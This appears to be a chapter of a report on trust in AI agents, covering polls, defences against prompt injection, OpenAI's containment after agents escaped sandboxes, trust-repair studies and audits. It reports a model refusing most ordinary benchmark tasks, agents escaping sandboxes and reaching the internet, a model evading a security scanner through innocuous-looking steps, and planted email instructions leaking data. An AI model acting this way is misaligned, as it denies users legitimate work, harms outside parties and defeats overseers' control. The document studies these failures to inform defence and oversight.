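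Many chatbot users also expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In the February figures, 49% of adults use chatbots and 71% expect AI to have this effect. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults must belong to both groups, which is at least two in five chatbot users.

Most chatbot uses require little trust. The most common was searching for information, at 42% of adults, while 20% sought medical advice and 10% emotional support. Someone who gets a poor recipe from a chatbot loses little and can check it before cooking, but giving an agent access to a mailbox is much riskier. A rise in chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that people trust agents with access to their accounts.

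People can also benefit from a tool they worry about. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. More people expected AI to be bad for society (40%) than for themselves (31%). Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who supports regulating AI, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses it to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children.

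Some people have little choice about using AI. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults said they read them. An employee whose company adopts an AI tool may use it every day without having decided to trust it. Use could therefore keep growing after an incident even if trust fell, particularly where refusing would slow someone down or annoy their manager.

### Britain and other countries

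Distrust of AI companies extends beyond the United States. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described August surveys in Europe and the United States that found more wariness than enthusiasm about AI, as well as distrust of technology executives.

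The British figure is close to the six in ten Americans who lacked confidence in AI companies in February. This does not show that the two countries trust these companies equally, because disliking a company is different from doubting that it will act responsibly.

Polls with identical questions in Britain and the United States would also help to identify the effect of incidents. British newspaper readers could learn about the Hugging Face attack as easily as Americans, but they were not in an American election campaign. If trust fell similarly in both countries after July, the campaign would be a less likely explanation. A fall only in the United States would more likely be due to American politics than to the attack.

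## What security controls prevent and what they cost

Whether people are right to trust AI agents depends partly on how well the agents' security controls work. Qi and colleagues place filters where an agent takes in information, checks on its plans before it acts, permissions and sandboxes where it acts, and logs throughout. Developers can also train the model to behave differently, or stop the whole system from outside.

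Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by hiding instructions in what the agent reads (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Researchers measure both how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refused to do anything would never carry out an attacker's instructions.

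### Training the model to resist manipulation

Developers can train a model on examples of hidden instructions and reward it for ignoring them. If the training works, the model reads the plumber's email, ignores the hidden request for Ruth's bank statements and finishes her task. Nothing outside the model checks whether the training has worked.

Newer models resist simple attacks much better than older ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models, in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Without further protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and so may have been too weak to carry out many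 of the attacks.

Despite GPT-5.5's perfect score, the true success rate of attacks could still be up to 0.4%, which would matter if an attacker kept trying. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large tests with attackers who adapt have found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

Caution can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the simulated environment with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in real use.

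### Filters

A filter examines text on its way into or out of the model. Simple filters look for known phrases, while others use a second model to delete anything in an email that looks like an instruction. Related techniques leave the email unchanged but mark it as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it.

Filters add little delay, and a company can add them to a model it cannot retrain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that its screen for users' requests took less than 5 milliseconds in internal tests. It also cites studies in which lists of forbidden patterns blocked under 30% of new attacks. That figure is second-hand and the paper's references are unreliable, but the explanation is convincing: attackers can reword a request until it no longer matches the list.

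Many published defences that rely on a model's judgement, including some filters, weakened once attackers adapted to them.

### Narrow permissions

With narrow permissions, ordinary software compares each action the model requests with a list of what the task needs and rejects everything else.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this approach on AgentDojo and found that it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points. Of the attacks the approach failed to stop, 14 (78%) requested the same type of action as the user's own task. For example, an agent that has to change a scheduled payment needs permission to do so, and an attacker can exploit that permission to make their own change to a scheduled payment.

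A more detailed rule could specify the payee and the maximum amount, but someone would have to write it for each task before the agent started work.

### Isolation

A sandbox contains the damage if an agent runs faulty or malicious code. Tallam and Miller point out that it does not prevent misuse of anything it permits. If the agent is allowed to send email, it can email private data to a stranger.

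Developers can isolate agents more strongly by running each one in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate operating system. According to the technology news site The Stack, this makes escape much harder but not impossible. Virtual machines would not have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face, because the agents left through a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use.

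A flawed sandbox can seem secure until a more persistent model tries to get out. The OpenAI model that bypassed its sandbox to post test results on GitHub took an hour to find a weakness. OpenAI says earlier models found none and gave up on that part of the task. A test with those models would have suggested that the sandbox worked.

### A reference monitor outside the model

The main difficulty with a reference monitor, which checks every requested action, is writing the policy it enforces. Ruth might tell her assistant not to share anything sensitive, but software needs an exact definition of "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that existing systems usually use a language model to translate such instructions into formal rules, without checking the translation.

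The monitor's location also affects what it can detect. A monitor in the operating system can detect that the assistant opened a file, but not that the file is a bank statement irrelevant to the plumber's invoice. A monitor in the mail program can identify a message's recipient, but cannot detect data leaving through the web browser. Covering every route may require several monitors, which must all apply the same policy.

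The rules also take work to maintain. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools can end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. If the monitor instead asks a person about every doubtful action, people start approving requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need the full check and approval in more than one form. People would get fewer questions, but someone would still have to assign each action to the right level.

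### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a reference monitor with information-flow control. It uses two language models, an idea that *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and that CaMeL was an exception.

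For Ruth's request to find the plumber's invoice and promise payment on Friday, CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The first model, called privileged, receives Ruth's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and sends a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the contents.
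3. The second model, called quarantined, reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so a planted instruction cannot make it send anything.
4. The interpreter labels the amount with its source and with who may see it. Anything the program calculates from the amount inherits the labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It could refuse, for example, to send private data to an address that came from a stranger's email.

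If an attacker plants a request for Ruth's bank statements in the email, the program still has no step that fetches them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only actions in a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, but only if the interpreter is correct and the request is trustworthy. If someone tricks Ruth into pasting an attacker's instructions into her request, CaMeL treats them as her own instructions.

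The plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker may still change the data used in a permitted action, such as the address for a reply. The policy is meant to block those changes. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

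Even a correct policy does not ensure that a document is true. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to pay her plumber's invoice into the account it lists, but someone has forged the invoice. The assistant would be following her request by paying the forger. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently built systems fail on similar cases and describes these cases as a general limit of information-flow control. A label can record that the account number came from an email, but Ruth would have to phone the plumber to find out whether the account is his.

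An attacker may also be able to influence which of the plan's steps the agent takes. If the plan is to accept a quote when an email calls it final and otherwise ask for another, whoever writes the email can influence which happens. Information can also leak indirectly, for instance if an outsider can work out a secret number from how often the agent contacts a website. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies judge one step at a time, so they may miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps.

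### CaMeL with several agents

Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not always protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants' details to a coworker. One agent searched a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, another coordinated the work and wrote the summary, and the third sent it. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third received the summary as part of its own instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

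The researchers prove that this is a general problem. If one agent can put an untrusted tool's output into another agent's instructions, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted text, and the whole system loses the guarantee.

The fix passes such results separately, in a form that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. Across the five models, the average rate of successful attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. These tests ran without data policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.

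### Lost task completion

Published accounts differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, and Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks (29 of 97), while stopping all 629 attacks. SecureClaw and another permission-based design, Progent, each completed 59 tasks but let some attacks through.

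*AutoDojo* (2026) also found that the share of ordinary tasks completed varied widely, from 26% to 67% across nine runs of CaMeL and a similar system, DRIFT, with different models. At most 6.4% of attacks succeeded.

The choice of model explains some of this variation. In a test of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Results also depend on preparation, because the planner must write its program before it receives any data and so needs a description of the form each tool's results will take. AgentDojo's original tool descriptions omit this information, and the researchers had to add it. *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

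Some losses come from the design itself, because an assistant that must fix its plan in advance cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks". The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the approach to such agents, which kept at most 57% of their performance.

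Running two models also takes longer. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails one after another could add more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and using ordinary programs to read structured documents. Both could help a company that handles thousands of similar invoices, but would help less with Ruth's varied errands.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

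*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. An operating system stops programs from reading files they don't have permission to read, without first determining whether they are malicious. An agent's controls should likewise hold whether a harmful request comes from a prompt injection, an ordinary error or a goal the model acquired in training.

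One good reason to rely more on the model is that training can greatly reduce successful attacks without limiting which tasks an agent can attempt, whereas controls outside the model take work to build and make the agent less useful. CaMeL could not have made GPT-5.5 any safer against the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, because none of them succeeded even without it. A model can also detect problems that are hard to write into a rule, such as a plumbing bill that is twice the agreed price.

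The paper argues that the model should not be the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misinterpret what the user has authorised. Its behaviour can also change between runs or when an attacker changes a few words. Adding a second model as a guard does not necessarily solve this, because attackers can develop one piece of text to manipulate the agent and another to evade the guard, then combine them.

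The disagreement is mostly about what happens when the model is wrong. If Ruth's assistant only sorts newsletters, a well-trained model may be enough, because a mistake does little harm and she can undo it. If it can make payments, even a rare failure could be expensive, and a fixed limit on the amount is worth some inconvenience. The paper favours having the model interpret the task and plan the work, while separate software decides whether each protected action may go ahead.

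Some developers also accept a less flexible agent. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns that deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". A company could build one assistant that only books meetings and another that only files invoices, each with fixed permissions. These assistants lose much of the appeal of a general one, but securing them is closer to securing an ordinary app.

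### Monitoring

A monitor checks an agent's activity and, if it looks dangerous, alerts someone or stops the agent. It can catch attacks that no rule covers, but often only after the agent has acted.

OpenAI describes a model that bypassed a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do so. Checking each action separately would not block any of the steps. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

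After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how small detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the breach looks serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

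The last rule addresses the failure in June, when staff received a correct alert and let the test continue. It requires anyone who wants to continue after an alert to justify doing so, but some harmless work will stop because nobody could explain the alert in time.

Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

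### Emergency stops

An emergency stop limits harm only if someone decides to use it and it works. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in how its environment looked up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours.

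The August rule for serious breaches would have required staff to stop it or rule out a real problem within about 50 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain part of the delay.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it does not need a working stop button in each researcher's program. The 35 seconds do not include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took far longer in September.

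### When several checks fail together

Developers often combine controls so that one can catch what another misses. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Suppose a shared fault disables all three checks 5% of the time. During the other 95%, they still miss 0.1% of attacks. The overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times the rate without the fault. The table shows the results for fewer or more checks.

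| Independent checks, each missing 10% | Missed with no shared fault | Missed with a 5% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 5.95% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| Four | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Adding a fourth check hardly helps if the shared fault remains. With three checks, halving the shared fault to 2.5% would reduce the miss rate to about 2.6%. A developer with a limited budget should look for what its checks have in common before buying another.

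Security controls can fail together when they share a service, a login, a supplier or a type of model. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, all depended on the same package service. Three filters built on similar language models may all miss the same cleverly worded email. Attackers make this worse by searching for whatever gets past every check, so the failures they cause are unlikely to be independent.

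Developers can sometimes make a shared fault less dangerous by choosing what happens when a control breaks. Control Room stops the models' output if the system itself goes down. A fault then interrupts research instead of leaving agents running with no way to stop them.

### OpenAI's controls in November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages of a model's development. The table follows 日本時事新聞's summary.

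| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside that environment | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation |

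During research, OpenAI uses security controls as well as alignment training to prevent harm, because a model may not yet have finished its safety training and takes far too many actions for people to check each one. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Three barriers surround them: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

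Once employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation offers much less protection at this stage because the model needs this access to be useful. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before employees start using it, and generally requires those who use its coding tool to have a second system review risky actions.

These measures have delayed research. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September escape, it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

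Evidence that the controls work comes mostly from OpenAI. Detection and response were faster in the September case than in the spring, when unauthorised communication between agents continued for weeks after staff had noticed some of it. But in September an agent could still reach the internet, even after the first round of improvements. The two cases differ in too many ways to measure how much the controls helped.

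OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack its containment. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Such tests are useful, but OpenAI cannot tell from the number of flaws found how many remain. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help to test its defences, using OpenAI's own models. The company is still working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

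### Whether containment can hold capable agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the systems that failed had not fully applied established principles. On this view, the gaps in OpenAI's package service show that its containment was incomplete, but they don't show that containment is impossible. The paper is responding to some critics who expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a flaw in anything meant to confine it.

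The reply is correct about that case, but someone could make it after any escape, because every escape reveals a route the developer failed to close. To test the claim, a developer would have to specify in advance what a complete boundary includes, build it, and let strong agents attack it for a long time. OpenAI's tests come closest. They exposed flaws in hardened systems, which supports the critics' prediction, though OpenAI could then fix the flaws it knew about.

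The paper gives another argument for explicit rules: if a developer narrows what a policy permits and enforcement stays correct, everything that was blocked before remains blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since the new version may resist one attack better and another worse. But enforcement can break when engineers change a system, as OpenAI found after rebuilding its package service.

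Simpler boundaries should be easier to defend. The paper acknowledges that containment is hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services, whose many functions an agent can misuse. Removing live internet access closes many possible routes at once, although even the address-lookup system used in September turned out to be a route.

Containment is hardest to test for a model that is still in training. OpenAI can attack its sandboxes with the strongest model it has, but the model being trained inside them may become stronger than the one used to test them.

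## Whether apologies, repairs and outside checks restore trust

After a failure, a developer can improve its controls, but it also has to persuade people to rely on the system again. Most research on regaining trust comes from experiments in which one person works with one robot that makes a mistake and then responds to it.

### Apologies and explanations

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common responses and how researchers think each works. An apology expresses regret and encourages forgiveness. A denial shifts the blame, largely by giving people inaccurate information. An explanation tells them what happened, and a promise moves their attention from past to future behaviour.

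Apologies have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three studies in which robots' apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. This may be partly because apologies differ so much. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, list twelve components of an effective apology, including accepting responsibility, explaining the behaviour, offering to repair the damage and following through afterwards. Microsoft's apology for Tay, for example, left out the explanation.

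Harland and colleagues also cite an early study in which an apology made a system likeable again but did less to restore people's view of its intelligence. People who give an agent access to their mailbox need to trust its intelligence as well as like it.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested whether explaining a refusal affects trust. They had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, which the player did not know. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy". The others saw a message saying that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot was available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points.

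| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, so the explanation did little to limit the initial loss. By the end, however, players who had received it had regained 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others.

The results of a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, were less encouraging. Scores fell by 5.79 points with the explanation and 6.35 without it. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues treat them as further support for explanations because only the second was statistically significant. "I'm busy" is also a curt message, so politeness may account for some of the difference in the ratings. The robot also had a good reason for refusing, whereas a developer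 whose agent has leaked private mail usually has no good reason to give for the leak.

Trust is harder to restore after repeated failures. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes an experiment in which none of the four responses tested fully repaired trust after a robot had made three mistakes. The experiment had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot*. Webb and colleagues point out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes. A later analysis of 22 studies, each with a comparison group that received no repair, also found that trust is hard to regain and that apologies are not always enough (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

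*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* suggests that trust can fall below its starting level after a failure, so rebuilding it takes a larger rise than building it did. For example, if a new user's trust begins at 5 out of 10, grows to 7 and then falls to 3, the developer has to regain four points to return to 7, compared with the two it first gained.

### Broken promises and visible fixes

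A robot's promise to do better can raise trust, but it is risky because the robot may fail again. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. They also report that in *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and then failed again than in one that did not respond to its failure at all.

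The value of a promise therefore depends on how likely another failure is. Suppose keeping a promise raises trust by one point and breaking it lowers trust by three. Making the promise then raises trust on average only if the chance of another failure is below 25%. Developers of learning agents can rarely be that confident. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service that its agents had misused, the agents found another way out within days.

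A company can also break a promise without having an incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments about pausing and advised it to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments".

A visible fix may be more convincing than a promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In an online study, even an imperfect attempt at repair led to more trust than doing nothing.

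In their own experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times, by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. After a failure, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised vaguely, or gave an apology with an exact description of the fault and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece. Participants rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure, whether vaguely or exactly. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the correction, because the robot always combined it with an apology and an explanation.

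Participants also lost less trust when the same fault recurred than when the faults varied, perhaps because people can learn to allow for a familiar weakness. This is not very reassuring for security, where attackers look for new weaknesses.

The finding about robots that correct themselves does not transfer easily to agents either. If Ruth's assistant could recall messages, change addresses and resend attachments without asking, it could quickly correct its own mistakes. But it would need broad permissions, which an attacker could misuse through a prompt injection.

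### Failures of competence, honesty and care

People seem to respond differently when a system lacks an ability than when it breaks the rules. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), competence failures mainly reduced trust in a robot's performance, while integrity failures did more damage to moral trust. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) studied a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise to the player. According to Webb and colleagues, an apology could help when people blamed the failure on a lack of competence.

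*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* draws on research about people to argue that explanations suit failures of competence, while failures of integrity need a different response. It treats most algorithmic errors as failures of competence. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* adds a third kind of failure, harm through neglect.

The Hugging Face incident arguably involved failures of competence, care and honesty. OpenAI did not know that its agents could get out through the package service, a failure of competence that a technical report can explain. Staff who received a correct warning in June and let the test continue could seem neglectful. If the company also kept quiet about related incidents, as reporters later found, a better description of the sandbox would not resolve complaints about its silence.

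The explanation that restores the most trust may be inaccurate. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave various reasons. Blaming an outside cause restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. Companies therefore have an incentive to blame somebody else, as Meta did when it attributed its model's break-in to a supplier's mistake. Meta may well have been right, but outsiders need evidence about the configuration to judge.

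### From one robot to an industry

These experiments are only a partial guide to how the public will judge AI companies. Webb's players saw how the robot behaved when it returned to help with the remaining fires. Someone who reads that OpenAI has closed a gap in its network doesn't get to see how the system behaves afterwards. The players also had to use the robot for some fires, while many people can decline to use an AI agent.

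Real apologies also come from a different source than those in the experiments, where the machine apologises for its own mistake. After a real incident, a company apologises, and people may reasonably discount its apology because it wants to keep selling its product. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed OpenAI's transparency but added that being able to trust its people would be better.

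Many people who hear about a failure never hear about the repair. Suppose 30% of the public learns of an incident and loses trust, and a third of them later learn of the fix. Even if the fix fully restores their trust, the public regains only a third of what it lost. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because every participant sees both the failure and the response.

The larger loss of trust after a broken promise seems more likely to carry over, because journalists can compare a company's new failures with its old commitments. It is less clear whom the public would blame. If OpenAI promises secure testing and Google, which made no such promise, then has an incident, people who see all AI companies as alike may feel that the industry has broken its word.

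### When buyers cannot see security

Ruth would notice if her assistant started writing better letters, but not if its developer made it more secure. If buyers cannot tell secure assistants from insecure ones, they will not pay more for security, and a developer that spends money on it may lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

A certificate can distinguish secure developers from insecure ones if it is worth more to a developer than it costs a secure one to get, but less than it would cost an insecure one. Economists call this signalling.

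Suppose a certificate brings in $500,000 of extra profit and each audit costs $200,000. Developers can try again after failing, and each attempt is independent. A secure developer that passes 95% of the time pays about $211,000 on average to get a certificate ($200,000 ÷ 0.95). If an insecure developer passes 30% of the time, it pays about $667,000 on average. That is more than the certificate is worth, so only secure developers have a reason to apply.

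If the audit is lax and insecure developers pass 80% of the time, they pay only about $250,000 on average, so they will also apply and the certificate will no longer separate them from secure developers. The same happens with the strict audit if the certificate becomes much more valuable. If the certificate were worth $1 million, an insecure developer would gain from retaking the audit until it passed.

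An audit that is expensive for insecure developers is most useful if they can lower its cost only by improving their security. If they can pay a consultant to write convincing documents, the certificate may separate rich developers from poor ones. If the audit is too expensive even for secure developers, none will apply, and buyers won't be able to use the certificate to tell which developers are secure.

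### What a passed audit is worth

Buyers also need to know how much to trust a certificate. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that an assistant is secure before she sees an audit. A strict audit and a lax audit both pass 95% of secure systems, but the strict one passes 30% of insecure systems and the lax one passes 80%. The table shows what happens to 100 such systems under each audit.

| | Strict audit | Lax audit |
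|---|---|---|
| Secure systems that pass (of 60) | 57 | 57 |
| Insecure systems that pass (of 40) | 12 | 32 |
| Chance that a system that passes is secure | 57 of 69, or 83% | 57 of 89, or 64% |
| Chance that a system that fails is secure | 3 of 31, or 10% | 3 of 11, or 27% |

A pass in the strict audit raises Ruth's belief that the system is secure from 60% to 83%. A pass in the lax audit raises it only to 64%, although both audits treat secure systems the same way. An auditor that advertises only how reliably secure systems pass leaves out the most important number, which is how many insecure systems also pass.

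Secret retakes weaken even a strict audit. If developers can take the audit up to three times and publish only a pass, about 66% of insecure systems will pass, along with almost all secure ones. Ruth should then be about 70% confident that a system that passes is secure, not 83%. Publishing the failures would help her, but it might discourage developers from volunteering for an audit.

Real audits also cover only part of a system. An auditor who tested OpenAI's sandboxes but not the shared package service could have correctly passed the sandboxes and still missed the route the agents used to get out. A certificate applies to only one version, so it is weaker evidence after the developer retrains the model or adds a tool.

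### Security labels

A label shows buyers the result of an audit, for example on the box of a connected doorbell or in an AI assistant's settings. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* lists third-party certification as one of the safeguards that reduce the risk people perceive. But a label can make people feel safer without making them better at choosing secure products.

Testing whether a security label helps buyers trust the right products requires comparing secure and insecure ones. In an invented example, buyers rate their trust in a doorbell at 50 out of 100 without a label and 65 with one. They cannot examine its software, so they give the same ratings whether or not it is secure. An experiment that compared only labelled and unlabelled doorbells would find a 15-point benefit and miss that the label raised trust in insecure doorbells just as much.

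How closely trust matches security then depends on which doorbells get the label. Under the strict audit, 95% of secure doorbells and 30% of insecure ones get it. Average trust is about 64 for secure doorbells and 55 for insecure ones, a gap of about 10 points before rounding. Under the lax audit, insecure doorbells average 62 and the gap shrinks to about 2 points. Buyers respond to the label the same way in both cases, but the lax audit mostly raises trust in insecure doorbells compared with the strict one.

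More detailed disclosure could help expert buyers, but it takes work. *Know Your Model (KYM)* (Roszel, Hilger and colleagues, 2021) proposes 20 guidelines for documenting an AI system so that its developer can demonstrate its trustworthiness. The paper compares this to banks' legal duty to verify their customers' identity. It also cites a study of an earlier format, FactSheets, which developers found difficult and slow to complete, partly because they could not remember details of how they had built their models. Developers that keep good records from the start would find documentation easier, so the effort it requires might itself help to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

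### Safety cases and maturity levels

A safety case gives more detail than a label by setting out why a developer thinks a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can harm an outside organisation. The smaller claims could be:

- Agents can contact only the package service.
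- The package service fetches only approved software.
- If an agent gets out anyway, staff will stop the job before it does serious harm.

A reviewer can then ask for evidence for each claim. At OpenAI, the second claim turned out to be false in May 2026, and the third in July. A safety case would not have closed the gap, but it would have given someone a specific claim to test.

A safety case can also omit a crucial claim. For example, an agent might escape through an address-lookup system that nobody thought to list, as happened at OpenAI in September. Developers usually write their own safety cases, so a case provides assurance only if outsiders can examine the evidence and look for omissions.

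The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, by Steinmetz and colleagues, grades a system for a particular task on five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each dimension gets a level from 1, where the developer has not addressed it, to 4, where the assessment is comprehensive. A system must meet all of a level's requirements to reach it.

Ruth's assistant might be at level 2 for safety and security if another company supplies its protection against attacks and she can't verify that protection. To reach level 3, the assistant would have to prevent direct and indirect misuse, and testers would need to have deliberately attacked it. Only trusted parties could have access to Ruth's messages and the assistant's replies, and the developer would have to tell her where the assistant's training data came from.

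The levels can mislead someone who reads them as marks out of four. The performance level, for example, measures how well the developer understands the system, not how well the system works. An assistant that makes mistakes in 20% of replies could get a high level if the developer had measured the error rate carefully. Ruth could then decide to use it for drafts that she checks herself. Steinmetz and colleagues expect developers to use the model to describe their own systems, so its users still need some way to check the levels.

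### The outside investigation at OpenAI

METR and a Redwood Research scientist investigated the Hugging Face incident, and their investigation shows what an outside check can add when the company under investigation controls access. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis. The previous November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave building trust as one reason for inviting outside experts to test its models.

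OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and their takeover of more OpenAI servers after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. One of these, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is fair because some of the tasks were impossible, but a company could also use the answer to shift blame to the test.

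The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI again would want to know these things. The report is therefore much better evidence about what happened in July than about whether OpenAI has since become more secure.

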